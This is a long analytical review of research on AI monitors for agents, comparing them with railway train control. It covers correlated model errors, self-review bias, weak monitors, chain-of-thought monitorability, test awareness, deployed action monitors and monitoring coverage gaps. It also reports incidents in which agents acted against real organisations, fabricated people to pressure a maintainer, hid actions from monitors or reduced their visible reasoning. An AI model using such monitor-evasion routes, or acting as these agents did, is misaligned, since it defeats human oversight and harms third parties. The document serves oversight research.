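A developer who stops asking people to approve an agent's actions has to rely on AI monitors instead. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes limit how much a second monitor can add. Researchers also tested whether models are lenient when judging their own work, whether a weak model can monitor a stronger one, and how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor.

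### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

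Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence, and likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

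Kim and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers were when both models were wrong. If two monitors can only allow or block an action, they always give the same answer when both are wrong about a bad action, because both allowed it. These results therefore don't directly give the chance that a second monitor will miss a bad action that the first one missed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap. Nine models from seven families, meaning groups of related models from one developer, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.39, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always wrong together. A standard formula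 converts this into the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine models' votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models would not raise that number above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. But the nine models were also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes on three other tasks, including one where the panel was right 89% of the time.

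Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The rate is uncertain because it depends on few problems. But if all available models fail on the same problems, a developer can't solve those problems by adding more of the same models.

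### Monitors from different developers

Choosing monitors from different developers may reduce shared errors only modestly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families, though individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

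The reason is that correlation accounts for only part of the overlap. If two models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of bad cases, the share that both miss is:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The probes were wrong about roughly one false claim in five, so they would often have been wrong together by chance. Correlation matters far more for more accurate monitors. If two monitors each miss 1% of bad actions and ρ is 0.26, both miss about 0.27%, which is 27 times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. If ρ is 0.36, both miss about 0.37%. When misses are this rare, ρ plays almost the same role as β in the beta-factor model, and 0.26 and 0.36 are toward the upper end of the hardware range that Littlewood cited.

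On these figures, choosing a second monitor from a different model family would reduce the harmful actions that both monitors miss by about a quarter. This estimate assumes that the correlations carry over from factual claims to harmful actions, and from models that are often wrong to monitors that rarely are, but nobody has shown either.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) used a task closer to a monitor's work. It tested 24 models on 1,375 short programs, 172 of which contained deliberate flaws. The models came from nine lineages, which are groups that share their original training. Pairing a monitor with one from another lineage did not detect more flaws than pairing it with an equally capable one from the same lineage. Weak monitors agreed with each other least, mostly because they made different mistakes. A developer who picks the monitors that disagree most may therefore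 end up with the worst ones.

Jha also shows that these comparisons can be unstable. With 22 monitors, those from the same lineage agreed with each other significantly more than those from different lineages did. After Jha added two more monitors, the difference was smaller and no longer significant.

A developer would do better to start with the most accurate monitor available and test candidates for a second monitor on the bad actions the first one misses. The fact that a different company made the second model is weak evidence that it will catch those actions.

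Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two models each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error, because one of those claims must be false. A developer could similarly ask each of two monitors, in separate conversations, whether the user permitted an action and whether the user did not. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that this test can't expose a model that consistently rejects the true claim and accepts the false one.

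### Judges that favor their own family

Even a model that could recognize a bad answer may be too generous to a related model. This is hard to measure, because a judge that prefers its own family may be right that the family's answers are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided the problem by comparing how different judges treated the same family. Judges from four families compared answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. A family received a full point for a win and half a point for a tie:

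| Family that wrote the answers | Points from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every judge favored answers from its own model family, by about 3 to 8 percentage points. Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its scores for the others would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for people's opinions of the answers, but it shrank by 61% when they accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. This suggests that the effect may come partly from judges giving familiar writing higher scores.

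The order of the answers mattered even more. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judge picked a different winner 55% of the time. They averaged the results from both orders, but a developer who tests only one order could easily mistake the effect of order for a real preference.

Evidence on whether judges favor models from their own family is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models and found that judges favored any model whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy, so excluding judges from the same family wouldn't remove all of this bias. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions,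 by 51% to 41%.

### Models that review their own work

Preferring one answer to another is different from approving a harmful action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested approval more directly by asking ten models to rate an action in a new conversation, and then again in the conversation where the model had just taken it. In the second case, the models often rated the action as safer or more correct, and in one test a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

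The bias also made it harder for models to tell good code from bad. In a new conversation, a model rated a randomly chosen working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated the code in the same response that produced it. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The position of the code in the conversation mattered more, so a developer can easily avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for each review. Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when models rated fixed examples written by other models or people, so a standard test set could make a self-reviewing agent look safer than it is. The developer should therefore also test the monitor on actions it has just taken.

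### Weaker monitors and stronger models

Developers often want a monitor that is cheaper than the model it supervises, and a company's most capable model may have nothing stronger to check it. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied such gaps using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. Engels estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points if developers could use a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one:

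| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberate flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates come from curves fitted to game results, and they depend heavily on the games' rules. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) notes that some of the games favor the overseer and others favor the model it oversees. The estimates show that a large gap between the two can be a serious problem, but we can't use them to predict how many bad commands a weaker monitor would miss.

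General ability is also a poor guide to whether a model will be a good monitor. Jha's 24 monitors were probably all much weaker than the model that wrote the flawed code, but their scores ranged from below chance (0.05) to 0.80 out of a possible 1. The largest model in the study scored 0.17, while two somewhat smaller ones scored about 0.8.

Some monitors fail because they don't identify what to check. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a task where a 20-line program can achieve the best possible accuracy. The models fell short of that accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. The more capable models did not do noticeably better, although nine models are too few to reveal a small trend. Seven of the models also took a version of the test that specified what to compare, and their average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%.

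A train's computer can supervise a driver who knows far more about driving, because engineers have specified exactly what it should compare. A weak model asked only whether an action looks harmful has a much harder task.

Conventional software can also help a weak model find evidence. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave monitors hints from formal analysis, which uses logical rules to work out what code can do. The hints improved detection considerably, but the monitors still missed too many of the cleverest attacks when they were allowed very few false alarms. They usually noticed the suspicious code but then explained it as harmless or scored the risk too low.

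A weaker judge can also cause false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because the judges marked answers wrong when they couldn't identify the right one. A weak monitor may similarly block a command because it can't work out why the command is safe.

### What the written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how much a monitor can learn from this reasoning. GPT-6 Astra performed tasks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and output, or both. It did substantially better when it could see the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and output.

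The benefit of reading a model's reasoning depends on the type of misconduct. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions were usually clear enough without it. Reasoning is more useful when the same action could be honest or dishonest. For example, a model might do poor safety research because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models misleading hints and checked whether their reasoning and final answers mentioned the hints' influence. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning mentioned it, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of all cases where the hints influenced the model, neither mentioned it.

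Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found cases in which a monitor correctly flagged a bad answer when it saw only the answer, but accepted it after reading the model's justification. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reasoning helped when an agent mentioned a hidden task that its actions didn't reveal. The paper's main monitors still read only the actions, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing. A developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning, and blocking an action if either monitor flags it. This would cause more false alarms.

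Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In March 2026, Korbak and Carroll of OpenAI wrote that models' ability to control their own reasoning was then unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring. By September, OpenAI had reported a large increase in that ability. In one test, researchers told models how to write their reasoning, for example without certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-6 Astra complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5.

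GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also revealed less to monitors about its behavior in ordinary tests, where nobody had asked it to hide anything, mainly because the reasoning was shorter. When it was as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, most of the difference disappeared. Length matters because, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, a model has to reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning only if it needs written reasoning to carry out the plan. GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models can.

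OpenAI warned that if the decline continued, it would probably soon have much less confidence that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misconduct. A developer who relies on written reasoning should therefore measure its value again for each new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### A supervised model that adapts

The main objection to comparing AI monitors with train control is that the supervised model may respond to the monitoring. Train drivers don't study the brake computer for weaknesses, but a model may detect that it is being tested, or behave better when there are signs that it is being monitored. Its record under supervision could then be a poor guide to how it would behave unsupervised.

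Drivers adapt in limited ways. Some crews, for example, seem to have treated the 20 mph limit as a safe speed. But drivers work separately and have their own habits, whereas thousands of copies of a model may respond to a monitor in the same way, and a new version could change all those responses at once.

Some evidence suggests that models notice tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them in a simulation. In its reasoning, Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of cases, and Sol did in 2.8%. The figure was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, Astra expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misconduct in those tests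 was not substantial evidence either way about how it would behave elsewhere.

A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested. That is reassuring, but a model could recognize a test without saying so.

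*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raised the question of whether models would reveal less if they knew that someone was reading their reasoning. In at least one OpenAI test since then, telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write much less of it, and the monitor then occasionally missed misconduct. One result doesn't show how common this behavior is, but it makes the concern a practical one.

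### Checks that do not need cooperation

Some checks on an AI model work whether or not the model cooperates, just as a train's automatic brakes work whether or not the driver does. Software can refuse a payment above a fixed amount or keep an agent off the network. It can also compare files before and after a task instead of trusting the agent's summary. A model that knows about these checks still has to find a flaw in the software to get past them, and engineers can look for such flaws without the model's help.

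Monitors that read actions depend less on the monitored model's cooperation than those that read only reasoning, because a model usually has to do something to cause harm. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide misconduct during coding work, monitors that could see its actions were much better at detecting the misconduct. The model almost never escaped a strict monitor that saw everything. But OpenAI designed that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so it may be impractical for everyday use.

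Developers can also use probes, which examine a model's internal state rather than what it writes. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, 9.1% of false claims were accepted by both probes in a pair, compared with 13.3% for pairs of comparable written answers. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since the errors of two probes were at least as correlated as those of two written answers. The experiment used simple claims, so it doesn't show how well probes would work on a model that was trying to mislead them.

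This reply is strongest for actions with limits that software can measure. The objection remains strong for work that someone has to interpret, such as a research report that may leave out an important fact, and a good record in tests should count for less for such work.

### What tests can't show about rare misconduct

Researchers need examples of misconduct to test a monitor, but models rarely misbehave on request. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) warns that flaws planted by researchers may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. A monitor could learn to recognize only the planted flaws.

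Waiting for a model to misbehave naturally can leave too little data. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used a public version of OpenAI's tests on another model, and one part produced no results because the model never misbehaved. OpenAI leaves out results from some of its tests if they contain fewer than three examples of the behavior in question. Even with three examples, a monitor that caught them all could have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

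*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that a model can score well on every measure of how clear and honest its reasoning is and still evade its monitors. Developers therefore have to measure detection directly.

Bad cases are also far more common in tests than in ordinary work. In Jha's experiment, 12.5% of the programs contained a deliberate flaw. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 tasks, or 0.06%. A monitor whose alarms are mostly correct in a setting like Jha's could raise mostly false alarms in one like OpenAI's.

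We can't tell from those 34 flags how many serious cases the monitor missed. Suppose people carefully reviewed 3,000 of the unflagged tasks and found nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, as many as 0.1% of the unflagged tasks, or about 54, could still contain serious misconduct. The monitor could then have missed more cases than it caught, even if all 34 flags were correct.

A developer could learn more by collecting serious incidents discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints, and checking how many the monitor had flagged. The count would still exclude harm that nobody noticed.

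## AI monitors in use, assessed against the railway record

Anthropic and OpenAI now run monitors on real work and publish some results. The railway record suggests five questions to ask about each one:

1. Is the hazard defined? ETCS guards against a train exceeding a stated speed or distance, so engineers can tell when it has failed.
2. Does the checker have its own information? On the Cambrian line, the signallers' screen depended on the server they were using it to check.
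3. What happens when the checker fails? US trains that lose PTC on the way have to slow down, to speeds the regulator set in advance.
4. Can the supervised party switch it off? Drivers of some older locomotives could use a brake valve to keep PTC from stopping the train.
5. Has the proof grown as people did less of the checking? A US railroad has to prove much more to replace its signals than to add PTC on top of them.

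The last question depends on how much the monitor takes over. Some train control systems only warn the driver, while overlay systems add enforcement to the existing operating method and replacement systems take its place. The same AI monitor can be an overlay for one user and a replacement for another.

### Monitors that approve or block actions

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both decide whether a coding agent may carry out an action. Anthropic and Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the two monitors make mistakes:

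| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a file or web page to divert an agent from its task.

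The two columns aren't comparable, because the companies used different test cases. The 17% is the most realistic figure for missed actions, but it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

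Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms could be false. If one action in a thousand is bad, then of every 10,000 actions, auto mode would stop about eight bad ones and about 40 good ones. A false alarm matters less here than on a train, because the agent usually tries another way. Neither company says how many seconds of delay its monitor adds. Anthropic says only that a check by a separate monitor adds a round trip before the action runs.

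Both companies partly define the hazard. Auto mode blocks a long list of actions by default, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and users can add rules that the software enforces without using the monitor. But for most actions the monitor still has to judge whether the user gave permission, and Anthropic found that most of the monitor's misses were errors in this judgment.

The monitors differ in the information they receive. Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands so that hostile text in a file can't influence the monitor directly. As a result, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made it up. To fill one gap, Anthropic's software now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the monitor. This is a small equivalent of looking through a train's windshield. According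 to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's monitor receives the results of commands, along with the agent's visible updates. It can also look up information itself, but rarely does.

Auto mode can also lose a limit that a user has set, much as the Cambrian line lost its temporary speed limits when the control computer restarted. A user can tell the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, and the monitor will enforce that. The monitor rereads the instruction in the conversation each time, because the software doesn't store it as a rule. Long conversations are sometimes shortened to save space, and if that removes the instruction, the limit disappears. Anthropic warns of this in its documentation and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

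### When the monitor gives no answer

If auto mode's monitor returns no verdict, the software denies the action, which is the fail-safe choice. On some connections the company's servers do the checking. If they don't review a session, the user's own software sends the requests to a monitor instead. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the user goes back to approving actions by hand, which is a weak fallback for someone who has lost the habit.

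Anthropic has loosened its limit on blocked actions in runs with no user present. According to its engineering post, the software would end such a run after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. According to the newer documentation, the agent keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. An agent trying to get around the monitor would therefore get more attempts.

OpenAI's software stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If a check times out, it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. That is true, but a train driver who gets no signal is supposed to assume that proceeding is unsafe, and an agent whose check times out should probably do the same.

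The agent has few legitimate ways to switch either monitor off. Auto mode's default rules block it from altering its session history or using its own controls to change its permissions. But users can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and many start without any checks. OpenAI lets a user override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the monitor reviews and can refuse again. This is a better design than an override that a tired engineer could send to the wrong agent.

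### Whether the evidence grew as people checked less

Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages:

| Stage | Evidence published |
|---|---|
| Research preview that users could choose | The tests of 10,000 ordinary actions, 52 overeager ones and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
| Default in Claude Code for individuals and teams, August 2026 | A study of 1,053 testers, two outside tests and a comparison of real sessions |
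| Default in most Claude apps, late October 2026 | Further testing mentioned, but detailed figures only for Claude Code |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the preview as a middle path between approving everything and checking nothing. The evidence grew before the second stage, as a railway regulator would want, but at the third stage the monitor's scope grew faster than the published evidence.

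The outside tests are the most useful part. Anthropic had Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions for two weeks. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the stronger monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

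A second firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence about what the monitor adds.

The comparison may reveal more about OpenAI's monitor. With no restrictions, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about 69% of those that would have worked. In OpenAI's own test, the monitor detected 99.3% of prompt injections. The two tests used different attacks, Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version shortly before the results came out. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a detection rate measured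 by a developer will hold for other people's attacks.

Whether this is enough depends on what the monitor replaces. For a user who had turned off permission checks, auto mode is an overlay, and catching even 80% of bad actions would be a large gain. But if the user read every request carefully, auto mode replaces that review, and Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" in that case. Most of the August evidence compares the monitor with typical users, who approve almost everything, so it supports replacing their approvals but does not support replacing careful review.

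The monitor has also changed since Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default model has become Sonnet 5, and users can now choose another. A US railroad would need the regulator's approval for a change like that.

### Reviewing internal agents afterwards

Developers also use agents inside their own companies, often with more access than customers' agents have. Much of the monitoring of these agents happens after they have acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates this monitoring from blocking measures such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring, in which probes read the model's internal activity and a second model reviews its work. Suspicious cases go through an investigative agent and a further automated investigation before people respond.

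*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an incident in which an agent had reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue 900 in that time. In railway terms, the brakes were slow to act after a quick detection. Letting the monitor pause a run while a person reviews it would be an easy way to shorten the delay.

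After-the-fact review also depends on how much of the agents' work reaches the monitor. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, which included the company's code and interviews with about a dozen staff. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports their estimates that about 99.2% of the traffic from OpenAI's coding agent was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached the company's stronger models by another route was eligible.

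Gaps in coverage limit a monitor just as outages limit PTC. PTC was active 99.79% of the time on trains running where railroads had implemented it. A monitor that misses 10% of the bad actions it sees would catch about 68% of all bad actions at 75% coverage and 85% at 94%. Improving the model behind the monitor would do little about the actions it doesn't see. These catch rates assume that bad actions are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored routes, but an agent that knew which route was unmonitored could use only that one.

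Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found agents could, in principle, have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI reported that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR hadn't checked the fixes. In July, then, the answer to the fourth question was that the agents might have been able to switch the monitor off. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display an agent's work as critical to security, because a record is useful only if the agent can't alter it.

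An advantage of old records is that developers can search them again. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

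Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Together they found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. The fourth incident had also gone unnoticed for about seven months.

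After-the-fact review is closest to a warning on the railway scale, because it stops nothing by itself and its value depends on someone responding in time.

### Several models in a panel or a chain

A developer can ask several models the same question and follow the majority, or block an action if any of them objects. The nine models that Kohli tested were worth only about two independent votes, although such panels are attractive because their members seem to give independent opinions. Adding members also gives a panel no more information if they all read the same log.

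The systems at Anthropic and OpenAI look more like chains, in which one check decides what the next will examine. A chain saves money and reduces false alarms, but each check can miss some of the bad actions. If four checks in a row each pass on 90% of the bad actions they receive, and their misses are unrelated, only about 66% reach the end. In auto mode, the quick first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the slower second check raised the miss rate to 17% but cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%.

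Whether a panel or chain of models counts as an overlay or a replacement on the railway scale depends on what the developer removes when adding it. If people keep reviewing the same actions, the models are an overlay. If the developer argues that three models can replace one person because all three have to agree, the models are a replacement, and the developer should have to show how often all three miss the same action.

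### Classifiers on what goes in and comes out

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as safe and unsafe. Developers use classifiers to check what people send to a model and what it sends back, mainly to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes using them to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In a test with synthetic attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing required by about 24%. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, so the software can cut it off partway through.

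These classifiers do fairly well on the first question, because a written list of forbidden subjects is a much narrower target than "harmful actions". They are overlays on a model that developers have already trained to refuse such requests. Their information is poorer, though, and a classifier that reads one conversation can't tell whether someone has spread a dangerous project over ten.

Claude Code also scans the files and web pages the agent reads for planted instructions. When the scan finds something suspicious, it adds a note telling the agent to be careful. The scan is therefore a warning rather than an overlay, and the warning goes to the agent, which is the target of the attack. The monitor that checks the agent's actions provides the enforcement.

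Developers can switch classifiers off for trusted testers, who need to learn what a model could do without the classifiers. This is reasonable, but it removes one layer of protection, so the testers must rely on the others.

### A test with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, across seven models, of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools.

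In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

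The institute had no live monitor on the exercise. The behavior began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, then stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. As in OpenAI's incident, most of the exposure came from a slow stage in the chain, but here the slow stage was detection.

A US railroad that loses PTC has to run its trains more slowly, but AISI removed one protection while leaving the agents' internet access unrestricted. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Some tasks were also misconfigured in a way that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

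The conditions were so unusual that the incident is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but it is better evidence about backups. The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The outside project was protected by a person who examined the code and had every reason to care about it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

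### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has also reviewed the argument behind Anthropic's internal safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be relied on. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

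This is like concluding that a line is safe because its trains are slow. That may be true, but only until the trains speed up, and somebody has to improve the brakes before then.

Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one case, but here a reader of the published documents would have been too optimistic. The review was also limited, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change.

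Anthropic's report breaks the argument into numbered claims, which makes it easier to criticize. But many of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" where a railway safety case would have a hazard rate. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which no railway would accept as independent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. That seems right about the overall risk, but less true of narrower matters such as coverage, which METR and Redwood estimated in three weeks.

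METR's earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risk from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies took part by choice, whereas a railroad can't decline an inspection.

Reading a model's internal activity could eventually give monitors better information than the model's own words do. Anthropic's interpretability team reported progress in translating that activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They could still be useful as an overlay.

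### What the law requires of people

The main legal duty of human oversight comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024), which requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The Act also applies a kind of two-person crew rule to some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

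These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act leaves AI in trains mostly to railway law.

A general coding agent usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 14 doesn't stop a developer from replacing its users' approvals with a monitor. Even where the article applies, it sets no minimum for how many errors the person overseeing the system must catch. Manheim and Homewood complain that policymakers assert the value of human oversight without evidence or clear requirements. They cite a warning that a person in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell". Anthropic's paid testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have had the power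 to intervene that the article requires, but they lacked attention, which is much harder to require by law.

### The argument over human review

The best argument for less human review is that people aren't really doing it. When approval requests interrupt them too often, they find ways to stop the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Almost all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. If people leave an AI monitor on, it may well protect them better than approval prompts they have disabled.

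Trębacz and colleagues point out that coding agents soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. Auto-review stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does, so people can leave an agent working overnight. Manheim and Homewood argue that approving code changes in real time may mean little, since even a system's own developers often can't foresee what a change will do.

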